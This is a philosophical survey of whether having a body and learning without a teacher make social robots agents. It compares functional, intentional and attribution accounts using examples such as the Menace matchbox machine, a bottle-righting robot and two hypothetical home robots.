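# Functional Agency in Social Robots: Whether Learning and a Body Make a Robot an Agent

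## What it means to call a robot an agent

A social robot is a robot built to interact with people through speech, gesture, gaze, touch or movement. According to Nyholm (2023) in *Social Robots and Society*, most researchers take a robot to be a machine with a body that receives information through sensors and responds through actuators (motors and other moving parts) to perform some task. A Roomba vacuum cleaner is a robot by that standard because it detects furniture and steers around it, but it is not a social robot because its makers built it to clean floors, not to interact with people. Paro, which looks like a baby seal and responds to handling in a way that some people find soothing, is a social robot. NAO and Pepper, which have stylised human bodies, are also social robots.

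Learning is central to newer designs. In May 2026 Colin Angle, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba, showed a prototype called Familiar, a four-legged home companion. According to Fox News' *Robot pets with AI could soon live with you*, it has a soft, touch-sensitive coat, cameras, microphones and a memory that builds up over time. Banino (2026), in *The AI experts behind this adorable robot*, reports that its makers say it learns the routines and moods of the people it lives with, and that they expect to sell it from 2027. The Chinese company UBTech makes similar promises for its U1 humanoids. Mehrotra (2026), in *China's UBTech unveils eerily lifelike companion robots*, describes them as designed to learn routines, recognise emotions and hold conversations.

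Researchers define "social" differently. An older definition by Christoph Bartneck and Jodi Forlizzi requires a robot to follow the behavioural norms its users expect. Skillicorn, Billingsley and Williams (2018), in *The Design Space of Social Robots*, quote it and propose another, on which a system is social if it can infer what needs doing from models of the humans around it, and can update those models. On this definition, a delivery robot that steers through people on a busy pavement counts as social even if it never addresses anyone. A talking computer with no body also counts, so the definition covers a wider class than the one in dispute here.

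### The claim about bodies and learning

Some philosophers and roboticists hold that a social robot is an agent in a modest sense, called weak functional agency, if it has a body and learns without a teacher. A system has weak functional agency if it senses its surroundings, regulates its own behaviour towards goals and adapts through experience, whether or not it is conscious, reflective or responsible. This agency is called functional because it depends on what the system does and how its parts work together, not on what it is made of.

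This working definition combines several from the literature. Its adaptation requirement comes largely from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, whose three criteria Jackson and Williams (2021) apply to social robots in *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction*. The criteria are interactivity (the agent and its environment can act on each other), autonomy (the agent can change its state without direct outside prompting) and adaptability (the agent's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state). Jackson and Williams deliberately leave out goals because a robot's user cannot observe them.

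The goals in the working definition come from other sources. One is the theory of minimal agency by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, in which an agent regulates its exchanges with the environment according to a norm of its own. Their theory also requires an agent to keep itself alive through metabolism. The working definition drops that condition, and anyone who thinks the condition essential will regard what remains as too little to count as agency. In another recent definition, *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) treats a chatbot's agency as a capacity for goal-directed action, within programmed and learned limits, that adapts to context and comes in degrees.

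Embodiment, the other half of the claim, means having a body whose sensors, motors and physical form shape what the system can perceive, do and learn. This basic point is uncontroversial. *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (2019) notes that sensors and effectors limit what a robot can sense, handle and reach, just as they do for an animal. For example, a robot with no touch sensors cannot learn which kind of stroke a resident uses when calm. The embodiment hypothesis is far more contentious. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) states it as the view that learning to interact with the real world is the only way to obtain a general agent that can reason about that world. The claim about weak functional agency requires only a reason to think that a body contributes something to agency that software alone would lack.

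### A capacity, an attribution and a feeling

People use "agency" to mean three different things, and they easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about another. In the claim above, agency is a capacity of the robot. To find out whether a robot has it, a researcher must look at how the robot works, or at how it behaves under conditions that would reveal how it works.

Attributed agency is agency that people ascribe to a robot, through their judgments or their behavior, regardless of how the robot works inside. In *Perspectives on agency*, Takayama (2011) sets aside whether a thing really has agency and studies perceived agency, on the grounds that perceptions influence how people behave. Psychologists measure perceived agency with questionnaires, whose scores describe how respondents see the robot. On the scale by Gregory Trafton and colleagues, catalogued in the HRI Scale Database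 as the *Perceived Agency (PA) Scale* (2024), people rate how far an entity "acts with purpose", "has goals" or "can create new goals".

Snackbot, a robot that delivered snacks to people over several months, shows how much the agency people attribute to a robot can differ from its actual capacities. The robot moved between places by itself, but a hidden operator chose its destinations, moved its head and mouth, and selected its remarks from prepared scripts. Jackson and Williams observe that Snackbot was a social agent to someone ordering a snack, who saw only its behaviour, while its developers knew that a person was producing much of what looked social.

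The third use belongs to psychology. A person's sense of agency is the feeling of controlling an action and its effects. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, measured it in 24 people who steered a robot arm towards objects with a joystick. The arm's software blended two commands according to a simple formula:

*output = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × user's command*

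At α = 0 the person had full control of the arm's direction, and at α = 1 the software did. As α rose, performance improved and people's sense of agency fell. The arm in this study computed a straight line to a fixed goal, so the drop in people's sense of agency is not evidence for or against the arm being an agent.

Sense of agency and attributed agency influence each other, and how they do so depends on whose action is involved. *Rethinking personhood and agency* (Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo, 2026) reviews findings that people who see more agency in an AI system tend to feel less in control themselves, even when their actual control has not changed. *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency* (Roselli, Ciardo and colleagues, 2022) examines how people experience a robot's actions. Participants worked beside the humanoid iCub and reported when its actions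 and their own occurred. These reports measure sense of agency indirectly, because people tend to perceive an action and its effect as closer together in time when they feel they caused the effect. Participants showed a vicarious sense of agency over iCub's actions, and it was stronger in those who had been more inclined to attribute intentions to robots before the experiment.

Giving an order does not guarantee a sense of agency either. In an experiment modelled on earlier work with pairs of people, *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) found that people had no instinctive sense of agency over the outcomes of commands they gave a computer. This does not show that agency passed to the computer, because a person can feel no control over an outcome even when nothing else controls it.

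### Weak and strong notions in computer science

Computer scientists were calling programs "agents" long before companion robots learned household routines. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a conference report for the Canadian AI consortium IVADO, describes a continuing tension with philosophy on this point: AI researchers often describe agents without presupposing subjectivity or robust moral responsibility. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings set out the undemanding use of the word in their 1995 survey *Intelligent Agents: Theory and Practice*. Their "weak notion" of agency has four properties:

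- Autonomy: the system operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state.
- Social ability: it interacts with other agents, possibly including humans, through some communication language.
- Reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes there.
- Pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals and does not only respond to events.

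This list includes neither a body nor learning. Wooldridge and Jennings had software mainly in mind, and a program that runs continuously on a computer and exchanges messages with other programs can have all four properties. The weak notion therefore differs from weak functional agency, despite the similar names. The working definition requires adaptation through experience, which Wooldridge and Jennings do not. It also includes social ability in what makes a robot social, not in what makes it an agent.

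Their stronger notion keeps the four properties and adds mental concepts. The survey's section *A Stronger Notion of Agency* (1994) describes researchers who characterise an agent by its knowledge, beliefs, intentions and obligations, and a few who add emotions. As Lind (2001) reads the two notions in *Issues in Agent-oriented Software Engineering*, the weak one considers only a system's observable properties, while the strong one requires the program itself to represent beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly.

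Lind's reading of the strong notion of agency is stricter than the original. Wooldridge and Jennings accept a system that researchers either implement or merely conceptualise in mental terms, and the second condition is much easier to meet, since an engineer can describe almost any program as "wanting" to finish its task. The strong notion restricts what kind of machine counts only if the program must contain states that work as beliefs and intentions; otherwise it is just a way of talking about the machine. Even with that requirement, a data structure labelled "belief" would not satisfy most philosophers of action, who would want to know what makes it a belief.

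### Four ways for a robot to learn

Machine learning uses data to adjust a system's internal parameters (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs). The kinds of learning differ in where the signal for the adjustment comes from.

In supervised learning, people provide examples with the right answers, and the system changes its parameters to reduce its errors. For example, a home robot learns to recognise family members from photographs that somebody has labelled with their names.

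Unsupervised learning, in the narrow sense, means looking for structure in data without being given correct answers. The same robot sorts household sounds into groups, with the doorbell in one and the kettle in another, though nobody has told it what either sound is.

In self-supervised learning, a system learns from targets taken from the data itself, usually by predicting a withheld part from the rest. For example, a robot can predict what its camera will show after it turns left, then turn left and correct its model by comparing the prediction with the new image.

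Intrinsically motivated learning goes a step further, because it affects what the robot does next and so which data it collects. The learning signal is a quantity computed from the robot's own sensor data, such as novelty or learning progress, and not success at an assigned task. One common way to measure learning progress is:

*learning progress = average prediction error earlier − average prediction error recently*

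Suppose the robot pushes a ball and predicts where it will stop, and its prediction error falls from 20 centimetres to 12. Its learning progress is 8 centimetres, so it keeps pushing the ball. Once the error stops falling, learning progress drops to zero and the robot turns to another object.

In the claim about social robots, "unsupervised" covers the last three kinds, since none of them uses labelled examples or instruction. Unsupervised learning still depends on a designer. Longin (2020) points out in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence* that the developers of a self-learning system supply its learning algorithm and environment, though they do not write its rules of behaviour. This is true of all four kinds. In the example of the ball, an engineer decided that falling prediction error should count as a reward, over what period to average it, and how strongly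 it should affect the robot's next movement. The robot's history then determines that it pushes the ball and leaves the curtain alone.

### The learning robot and the frozen robot

Comparing two imaginary home robots with the same body, sensors and program helps isolate what learning contributes. The first has spent some months in a family's home and has learned from its sensor data when people eat, which rooms they use and who likes company in the evening. A technician copies everything it has learned into the second robot, then switches off the second robot's learning. The first robot (the learning robot) continues to adjust its parameters as new data come in, while the second (the frozen robot) never adjusts them again.

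The frozen robot still sees, hears and moves, and it keeps track of passing facts such as its position and battery charge. It still comes to the kitchen at seven because the family eats at seven. On the day of the copying, no visitor could tell the two robots apart by watching them. They behave differently when something changes. For example, if the family begins to eat at eight, the learning robot shifts its visit within a week or two, while the frozen robot keeps arriving at seven.

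Skillicorn and colleagues expect a similar divergence even between two autonomous robots that have identical hardware and software and both keep running normally, because each acts in its own location and the outcomes of its actions affect its later choices. The researchers conclude that wiping a robot's accumulated state and restarting it produces a new individual. Freezing changes a robot less than wiping does, because the frozen robot keeps its accumulated state and loses only the ability to add to it.

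Each robot has all four of Wooldridge and Jennings's properties: it acts without instructions, deals with people, responds to changes around it and takes the initiative. The working definition is harder to apply because it requires adaptation through experience. The learning robot meets this requirement. The frozen robot formed its habits through experience but no longer adapts, and the definition does not specify whether past adaptation is enough.

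Another difficulty is that the two robots behave alike at first. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) criticises definitions that infer agency from behaviour alone, because systems with quite different internal processes can then both be called agents. Anyone using such a definition must give both robots the same verdict on the day of the copying, whereas someone who considers their mechanisms could reach different verdicts.

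Four views of agency can be used to judge whether a robot is an agent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* gives the background to most of them. On the functional view, a machine is an agent if it senses, pursues goals and adapts. The intentional view, which owes most to the philosopher Donald Davidson, reserves agency for beings that act for reasons and whose own beliefs, desires and intentions cause their behaviour in the right way. On the living-system view, held by Barandiaran and colleagues, only something that maintains its own existence, as a bacterium does, has goals of its own. On the attribution view, observers assign agency, or it arises between people and machines as they interact.

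## The functional view: sensing, pursuing goals and adapting are enough

Defenders of the functional view begin their case with agents that people already recognise and that do little reflective thinking. They do not need to show that any robot thinks or feels.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that beings incapable of intentional action seem to exhibit genuine agency. Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, describe a young child or a chimpanzee that grabs a toy to play with it, without understanding the consequences. They warn that a definition of agency that demands too much rationality would exclude such cases, along with some people who have cognitive disabilities. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, counts companies, churches and trade unions as agents because they pursue goals across changing circumstances, though few people would credit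 a trade union with experiences of its own. These examples show that agency need not look like the deliberation of a single adult, but neither is a clear case of agency without a mind, since the child has wants and feelings and the union acts through people who have them.

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) define agents by features an observer can check, because an observer cannot inspect another system's mental states. They call the result "mind-less morality" because it allows something to do good or evil without free will, mental states or responsibility. Jackson and Williams adopt this argument for robots but concede that observation also requires inference. Saying that a robot responded to the doorbell means that it would have stayed still if the bell had not rung, which nobody can observe. They reply that inferring goals goes further beyond the evidence,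 since a robot that pulls on a door handle may intend to enter the building or may simply be programmed to pull on handles. This is a reason to be cautious about attributing mental states, but it does not prove that they are irrelevant to agency.

### States, rules and levels of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders start with an imaginary person, Jan, whom they describe only as something that produces effects on its environment. Under that description Jan is no different from an earthquake. To separate the two, they treat anything that changes as a set of states plus rules for moving from one state to another. A home robot's state might include its position, its battery charge and whether it has just heard the doorbell. Their three criteria for agency then apply to the robot as follows:

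- Interactivity: the doorbell changes the robot's state, and the robot's arm opens the door.
- Autonomy: an internal timer sends the robot to its charger at midnight, with no prompting from outside. This is a much weaker requirement than self-government.
- Adaptability: after two weeks of late dinners, the robot's rule for when to visit the kitchen changes from seven to eight.

Whether a system meets these criteria depends on the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer takes into account. Floridi and Sanders illustrate this with three people discussing what is probably a car. A collector mentions its anti-theft device and single previous owner, a hobby mechanic mentions the replaced engine, and an economist mentions the price of spare parts. Each description can be accurate without including everything.

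Whether something appears to interact with its surroundings also depends on how long it is observed. A rock does not interact with anything in a thirty-second video, but someone who could watch it erode over centuries would see it interact with wind and water. Floridi and Sanders deny that this makes all descriptions equally good, because observers can compare levels of abstraction by how informative they are, how much they explain and how well they fit the data.

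### The matchbox machine

Their main example is Menace, a machine that learned to play noughts and crosses. Michie (1963), in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, describes how he first built it from matchboxes and coloured beads and later simulated it on a Pegasus 2 computer. Menace has about 300 boxes, one for each position in which it may have to move. The beads in each box stand for the legal moves from that position. To make a move, the operator finds the box for the current position and draws a bead at random.

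Menace learns after each game, and after enough games it stops losing. If Menace has lost, the operator removes the bead it played from each box it used. After a draw the operator puts each of those beads back in its box with one more of the same colour, and after a win with three more. Suppose the box for the empty board holds four beads for each of three opening moves (corner, edge and centre), so the chance of a corner opening is 4 in 12, or 33%. If Menace opens in the corner, a win raises that chance to 7 in 15, or 47%, and a loss lowers it to 3 in 11, or 27%.

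Whether Menace is adaptable depends on what the observer can see. Someone who watches a single game sees it respond to its opponent and choose moves, but can't tell whether it learns. Someone who watches a whole tournament can show statistically that its way of choosing moves has changed, so at this level Menace meets all three criteria and is an agent. An observer who also sees the boxes and the operator's manual finds that the number of beads changes but the instructions never do. Floridi and Sanders conclude that at this level Menace is not adaptable and so is not an agent.

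The difference is easier to see in symbols. For the tournament observer,

*chance of each move = f(board)*

and *f* changes from game to game. For the observer who sees the boxes,

*chance of each move = F(board, beads)*

and *F* stays the same. The second formula counts as part of the machine's state what the first counts as part of its rule.

An engineer can rewrite any learning program in this way. In a neural network, the numbers that training adjusts replace the beads, and the training procedure replaces the manual. The argument therefore applies to every learning robot whose developer understands its program. Floridi and Sanders think that a level at which the code is hidden suits most modern software, because users cannot read the code. Oddly, this implies that if a company published its code, the software would stop being an agent for anyone who read it.

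### An agent to its user and not to its developer

Jackson and Williams accept this consequence for robots. At the user's level, which covers what a robot does and how it looks and sounds, a robot can be interactive, autonomous and adaptable. At the developer's level, which includes its algorithms, they hold that most current robots are not adaptable, because learning only updates the robot's state according to fixed rules. They say this applies to deep neural networks too. These networks are hard to understand because nobody can fully trace how the state produces the behaviour, but they argue that this difficulty is not evidence that the rules change.

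The same reasoning would seem to imply that people are not agents. A neuroscientist could treat the connections in a brain as its state and the laws of chemistry as its fixed rules, and human learning would no longer count as adaptability. Jackson and Williams respond to this problem by accepting that humans are adaptable and dismissing as useless any level of abstraction at which nothing is an agent. But if a level can be useless for judging people because it hides their learning, a defender of robot agency can say the same about using the developer's level to judge robots. The only reason Jackson and Williams give for treating the two cases differently is that developers actually know a robot's state and rules.

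The defender can also cite Floridi and Sanders themselves, who note that adaptability can follow from interactivity and autonomy if a system stores its rules as part of a state that the observer can see. This is hard to reconcile with their verdict on the open matchboxes, where the beads are visible and determine how Menace plays.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a reply to Floridi and Sanders, suggests a better way to describe what a developer sees. It distinguishes programs by whether the table that controls them is unmodifiable, modifiable or fully modifiable. A developer who knows all the code can see which kind of table a program has, and so can tell whether the machine is able to revise what controls it. Whether to call that revision a change of rule or a change of state is then mostly a choice of terms.

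Jackson and Williams add an architecture level between the user's level and the developer's. An observer at this level knows the main parts of the system, such as onboard software, cloud computers and human operators, but not how each part works. At this level, a robot that does its own computing may be an agent, but a remotely controlled robot is not an agent in its own right. Owners of home robots could easily know this much, and they would then be able to tell that a hidden operator controlled Snackbot's conversation.

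They also propose treating "perceived" agency as agency at the user's level and "actual" agency as agency at the developer's level. This conflates what users can observe with what they conclude from it, and attributed agency consists of those conclusions. One user may watch a robot adapt for months and still refuse to call it an agent, while another may call a robot an agent although it never adapts.

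### What makes an agent social

To define social agency, Jackson and Williams borrow the concept of "face", the public image that people want to preserve, from research on politeness. Positive face is the wish for others to approve of one's self-image and wants, and negative face is the claim to be free from imposition. An action is social if it threatens or affirms someone's face, and a social agent is an agent that can perform such actions. Snackbot affirmed people's face when it praised their choice of snack and threatened their face when it asked them to move out of the way.

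The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson proposed a formula for the weight of a threat to face:

*W = D + P + R*

*D* is the social distance between speaker and hearer, *P* is the hearer's power over the speaker, and *R* is how much the act imposes in that culture and situation. If a robot asks a guest to carry a heavy box, *D* is greater than if it asked a member of the household, and *R* is greater than if it asked the guest for the time. Jackson and Williams use the formula to show what kinds of facts make an action social, and do not claim that anyone can measure these quantities precisely.

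This definition requires neither a body nor feelings. The robot does not need face of its own, as long as it can affect the face of the person it addresses. Something that affects face but lacks autonomy or adaptability is, in their terms, a "social actor" and not a social agent. They apply this distinction strictly, so some robots that other researchers call social agents do not qualify, because they show users no sign of adapting. They also argue that a self-driving car that learns from road conditions can be an agent to its passengers without being social, since its turn signals are not directed at anyone in particular. Face is therefore a criterion for whether an agent's behaviour is social, not for whether the robot is an agent.

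### The robot that sets bottles upright

Floridi and Sanders leave goals out of their criteria. They say that adding goal-directed behaviour need not exclude machines, but that a definition without it is more useful for studying groups and organisations. Christian List and Philip Pettit, who also write about groups, require goals. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) sets out the three conditions that their 2011 book treats as necessary and jointly sufficient for agency: representational states, which function as beliefs; motivational states, which function as desires; and the capacity to process both and act on them.

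Pettit describes their example, a simple robot that keeps objects upright on a table. Its sensors scan the glasses, cups and bottles and register whether each is standing or lying on its side. When the robot detects a fallen bottle, it rolls towards it, grips it and lifts it upright. If the next bottle is larger or further away, the robot makes different movements to reach the same result. The robot represents how things are on the table, has a motivational state that sets how they should be, and moves the objects to match.

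Pettit uses a sunflower to show why pursuing a goal is not enough for agency. The plant reliably keeps facing the sun, yet calling it an agent seems implausible to him. An agent must be able to pursue its goal through greater changes in circumstances than the changing angle of the sun. The table robot can do so even though it has only one goal. It can also fail at representation, since in poor light it may misjudge whether a bottle is standing, and at execution, since it may knock a bottle off the edge of the table. Defenders of the living-system view would object that these are failures only by the designer's standard.

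The robot in this example doesn't need to learn. An engineer could write its whole program in advance, and it would still meet List and Pettit's conditions. Menace, by contrast, does learn, but Floridi and Sanders can call it an agent without deciding whether it has a goal. The working definition of weak functional agency is stricter than either account because it requires both goals and adaptation.

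Shea argues in *Representation and Agency* that accounts of this kind also imply a need for coherence, meaning that an agent's actions should not undermine one another's goals. The table robot has only one goal, so it has little opportunity for such conflict. A home robot that must keep its battery charged, greet visitors and avoid waking the baby needs some way of balancing these goals, because the noise of rolling to the door could wake the baby.

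### Accounts that allow for degrees

List and Pettit's conditions apply equally to the table robot and to a multinational company. Several philosophers think that a useful account should also say how agents differ. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, distinguishes kinds of agency by what a system can do. He has no objection in principle to approaches based on intention, but thinks it better to ask about a machine's functions first. A home robot illustrates his kinds, each more demanding than the one before:

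- Basic agency: the robot pursues a goal using representations of its surroundings. It finds toys on the floor and puts them in a box.
- Principled agency: it pursues the goal within rules. It never opens a closed bedroom door to look for toys.
- Supervised and deferential agency: it also acts under an authority that can stop it or take over. A parent can call it off.
- Responsible agency: it understands criticism of what it does, and can defend its conduct or change it in response.

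Each kind of agency may be limited to one domain, such as tidying or driving. Nyholm argues that an automated car has the first three kinds but not responsible agency. He compares the car to a small child, who also follows rules under supervision and cannot yet argue for its choices, but who has agency in many more domains.

Nyholm also asks who started the activity. When a child plays with its toys while a parent watches, the child is acting individually. When the parent tells the child to rake leaves and checks the work, Nyholm regards the result as collaborative agency, even if the child does all the raking. An automated car likewise drives to a destination that someone else has chosen. A robot can therefore have fairly sophisticated agency without choosing its own goals. Who started the activity also bears on who is responsible for what robots do, a question that defenders of the intentional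 view stress. None of Nyholm's kinds of agency requires unsupervised learning, though a responsible agent must be able to change its behavior when someone gives it good reason to.

Longin argues that agency comes in degrees because the usual definitions are either too narrow or too broad. A narrow definition, based on intentions and reasons, excludes every current AI system, while a broad one, based on regulated interaction with the environment, includes them all and so cannot distinguish a diagnostic program from a humanoid robot. He proposes a scale with the broad notion at the bottom, the narrow notion at the top and other sets of criteria in between.

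Longin's main candidate for the middle is a "minimal theory of mind", which the philosopher Stephen Butterfill and the psychologist Ian Apperly developed to explain how young children and animals keep track of what others believe without thinking about beliefs as such. Suppose a child puts her shoes under the stairs, and her father moves them to a cupboard while she is out. A robot with this capacity that saw both events would link the child's movements to the goal of finding her shoes, record that she last encountered them under the stairs, and predict that she will look there. Longin argues that learning patterns from data is not enough for this, because the system must be designed to attribute goals to what it observes. Programs built around explicit beliefs, desires and intentions also fall short if they track their surroundings without attributing goals to others.

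This ability would be valuable in a social robot, but it is less clearly a measure of agency. A solitary predator could plan a hunt skilfully without keeping track of what other animals have seen. On Longin's middle criteria, it would rank below a robot that kept track of what people had seen but did very little with that knowledge.

Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, avoids this problem by replacing the single scale with an agency profile that has five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, the ability to affect the surrounding world directly, long-term planning and acting for reasons. A chatbot that can plan a two-week holiday but cannot move objects might do well on planning and poorly on direct effects, while a tidying robot might show the opposite pattern. A body has some importance in this profile because wheels and a gripper let a robot affect its surroundings directly,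 but agency does not require one.

*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) likewise recommends thinking of agency in several dimensions, each more or less developed, rather than looking for one standard definition. However, comparing two systems on these dimensions does not always show which is more of an agent. Someone who needs a single answer has to decide how much weight to give planning compared with, for example, a physical ability such as moving furniture.

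### Thermostats and paint

Critics object that functional definitions include too much. A thermostat senses when a room falls below a set temperature and turns on the heating. If sensing and pursuing a goal make something an agent, the thermostat looks like one, and we learn very little about a robot by calling it an agent.

The objection affects some definitions more than others. Floridi and Sanders discuss a hospital thermostat that monitors patients' wellbeing as well as the temperature. They judge it interactive but neither autonomous nor adaptable, and say it would become an agent only if it could regulate its own criteria for operating. Jackson and Williams, by contrast, say that setting a thermostat to a new temperature could count as adaptability at some levels of abstraction.

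Floridi and Sanders give a more awkward example, SmartPaint, a coating whose electrical properties change when it detects vibrations that could lead to fractures in a structure. Floridi and Sanders classify the paint as an agent if an observer records the vibrations and electrical changes over time but has no model of how the paint works. This example is unlikely to persuade people who doubt that a thermostat is an agent. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* criticises the use of the three criteria more generally, and objects that Floridi and Sanders essentially treat moral agents as systems viewed through a particular level of abstraction.

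List and Pettit's conditions exclude the paint more easily, since it does not vary its behaviour to bring about a result. The thermostat is harder to exclude, because one could call its temperature reading a representation and its set point a desire. It still fails by the reasoning Pettit applies to the sunflower, because it copes with changes in only one quantity and has only one response to them. But Pettit relies on intuition to judge which variations are significant, and gives no measure for settling borderline cases.

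One reply is to accept that a thermostat has some agency and deny that this is a problem for the functional view. If agency comes in degrees, a thermostat can have a very small amount. Symons and Abumusab reject the "threshold model", on which a single set of criteria separates agents from everything else. They note that the same automated car may act competently on an open highway and poorly in a crowded city centre, and may have almost no ability to deal with local customs, such as how drivers make way for an ambulance. Asking what a system can do, and in which settings, is more informative than asking whether it meets a threshold for agency.

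Saying that agency comes in degrees does not fully answer the critics, who can still ask why the scale starts with thermostats and not rocks. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, keeps the degrees but adds a minimum. An agent must have, at least in part, perception, standing commitments, a way of weighing what matters in the present situation, constraints on what it may do, and feedback that revises the rest. Feedback control explains how a system approaches a target once it has one, but not how one of several targets becomes active. A thermostat has only one target, whereas a home robot with a low battery, a ringing doorbell and a crying child has several to weigh. Ferreira's minimum is a theoretical proposal with no experiments to support it, but it is based on a real difference in how the machines work.

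Another reply is that the idea of a goal helps explain what the table robot does, but not what a simple thermostat does. An engineer can predict everything the thermostat will do from the fact that a metal strip bends as it cools and closes a circuit. A record of the robot's past motor commands, however, would be a poor guide to what it will do when someone puts down a bottle of a new shape in a new place. Someone who knows the robot's goal can predict that the bottle will end up standing, without knowing which movements the robot will make.

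This reasoning is close to that of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who treats predictive success as central to whether a system has beliefs and desires. One objection is that usefulness depends on the observer, so agency does too. Functionalists can answer that the prediction succeeds because of how the robot works. Pettit says there is a fact, if a somewhat indeterminate one, about how organised groups would adjust their attitudes and behave in situations that have not arisen. The same is true of a robot with working sensors and a program that links them to its goal, even if nobody finds the description useful. This is the most convincing of the available answers to the thermostat objection, because it justifies the line between the two machines and allows degrees on either side of it.

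### The two home robots

Of Floridi and Sanders's criteria, only adaptability separates the learning robot from the frozen robot, and the difference shows only to someone who watches for long enough. A visitor who stays for one evening would miss it, as would someone who watches a single game against Menace rather than the whole tournament. A family that moves dinner from seven to eight and keeps both robots for another month would see it. At the family's level of abstraction, the learning robot is an agent and the frozen robot is not.

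A developer who follows Jackson and Williams would deny that either robot adapts. But the developer could not predict which robot will be in the kitchen at eight without knowing that only one of them can revise its stored habits. The family's level is better for judging adaptability because it includes this difference, which the developer's verdict leaves out.

On List and Pettit's account, both robots are agents. If someone leaves a chair in the kitchen doorway, the frozen robot represents the obstacle and finds a way round it, and when its battery runs low it heads for the charger. Its mistake about dinner resembles the table robot's mistake in poor light, except that further evidence will never correct it. As the household changes, the frozen robot will make more mistakes of this kind and achieve its goals in fewer and fewer situations. On Nyholm's account the two robots still have the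 same kind of agency, because switching off learning removes neither the goals nor the representations. In Dung's terms, the frozen robot's goal-directedness would probably decline over time.

On the functional view, it is better to count both the frozen robot and the learning robot as agents, though only the learning robot fully meets the working definition. Strictly applied, Floridi and Sanders's criteria imply that the technician ended the frozen robot's agency by switching off its learning, even though it did exactly what it would have done that evening with learning on. That is hard to accept, because a person who could form no new memories would still be acting when she got up to make tea. Learning lets a robot keep pursuing its goals through changes that nobody prepared it for, but a robot can be an agent, in List and Pettit's sense, without it.

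## The intentional view: robots behave but do not act

On the functional view, the frozen robot acts when it comes to the kitchen at seven, because it senses its surroundings and pursues a goal. Defenders of the intentional view think this leaves out the most important feature of action, that people do things for reasons. They can accept that a robot's behaviour is flexible and successful, but they deny that the robot has reasons of its own.

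### Acting for a reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this view to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who both explained action in terms of intentional action. Suppose a woman comes home and turns on the light, which alerts a burglar she did not know was there. Turning on the light and alerting the burglar are two descriptions of one event. She did not alert the burglar intentionally, but it is still something she did, because she intentionally turned on the light. If she had stumbled in the dark and hit the switch with her shoulder, the event would not have been intentional under any description, so it would not have been an action.

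Davidson also gave a causal account of what makes an action intentional, now known as the standard theory. According to this theory, an event is an action if it meets three conditions under at least one description:

- The agent has a desire and a belief that make the event reasonable from the agent's point of view. The woman wants to see the room and believes that pressing the switch will light it.
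- The desire and the belief cause the event.
- They cause it in the right way.

Many later philosophers, including Michael Bratman, treat intentions as separate states that people use to make plans and carry them out. The theory does not require conscious deliberation. A driver who changes gear out of habit is still acting, because the habit serves her aim of getting home.

Davidson's example of a climber shows why the third condition is necessary. The climber is holding another man on a rope and intends to loosen his grip to rid himself of the weight and the danger. This intention unnerves him so much that his hand slips open. The intention has caused the movement he intended, but he has not performed an action. Philosophers still disagree about how to define "the right way", which has been the theory's most persistent problem.

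The theory can be applied to a home robot that raises its arm as a guest comes in. The guest would see much the same movement in each of these cases:

- A short circuit jerks the arm upwards.
- The door sensor triggers a wave that an animator recorded in advance.
- The robot registers that the guest is looking the other way, has the goal of getting the guest's attention, and calculates that a wave would achieve it. The result of this calculation moves the arm.
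- The robot makes the same calculation, but the processor draws so much current that the voltage drops and the arm jerks up before the command to wave reaches it.

The short circuit is a mere event. The recorded wave is behaviour, and the animator had a reason for it, but the robot has no state that represents the guest or a purpose. The voltage drop is analogous to the climber's slip. Only the planned wave could be an action. If it is one, and the motor noise wakes the baby, then waking the baby is also something the robot did, though unintentionally.

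Whether the planned wave is an action depends on whether the robot's internal states are really beliefs and desires. Davidson thought that such states require language, and therefore that only humans have them. That requirement excludes the chimpanzee that grabs a toy, but it no longer clearly excludes robots, since some can now hold conversations. According to Facal, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argued at the IVADO conference that large language models, the programs behind current chatbots, have no beliefs, desires or intentions and only reproduce statistical patterns in text. Her argument explains how a machine could be fluent without beliefs, but it does not prove that beliefs are absent, because a system might reproduce those patterns using states that represent what the text is about.

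### Where a robot's goals get their content

Philosophers use "intentionality" for something broader than having intentions. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, define it as aboutness, which a belief about icebergs has and an iceberg lacks. A shopping list is about milk and bread only because somebody wrote it to mean those things, so its intentionality is derived. Original intentionality, which many philosophers attribute to human thought, does not come from anyone else's thoughts.

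According to the argument against robot agency, one number in a robot's memory stands for a guest in the hall, and another makes greeting guests a goal, because engineers designed the software to use them that way. A reason to wave consists of a belief and a goal like these, so if both get their content from the engineers, the reason belongs to the engineers and the robot merely carries it out. *Machine Intentions*, which defends AI researchers on one point against such scepticism, describes a parallel argument that a machine's agency is at most derived from its designer's, even if its behaviour sometimes surprises the designer. For example, a chess program may find a move that its author would never have considered, but it plays to win because the author designed it to.

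In a passage that Nanay (2006) quotes, Daniel Dennett says that human intentionality is derived in just the same way as that of robots, because it is a product of nature's technology. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) replies that Dennett fails to establish this for thoughts, which give language and street signs their meaning. The comparison with nature is indeed weak, because engineers have thoughts from which a robot's states could derive their content, whereas natural selection has none.

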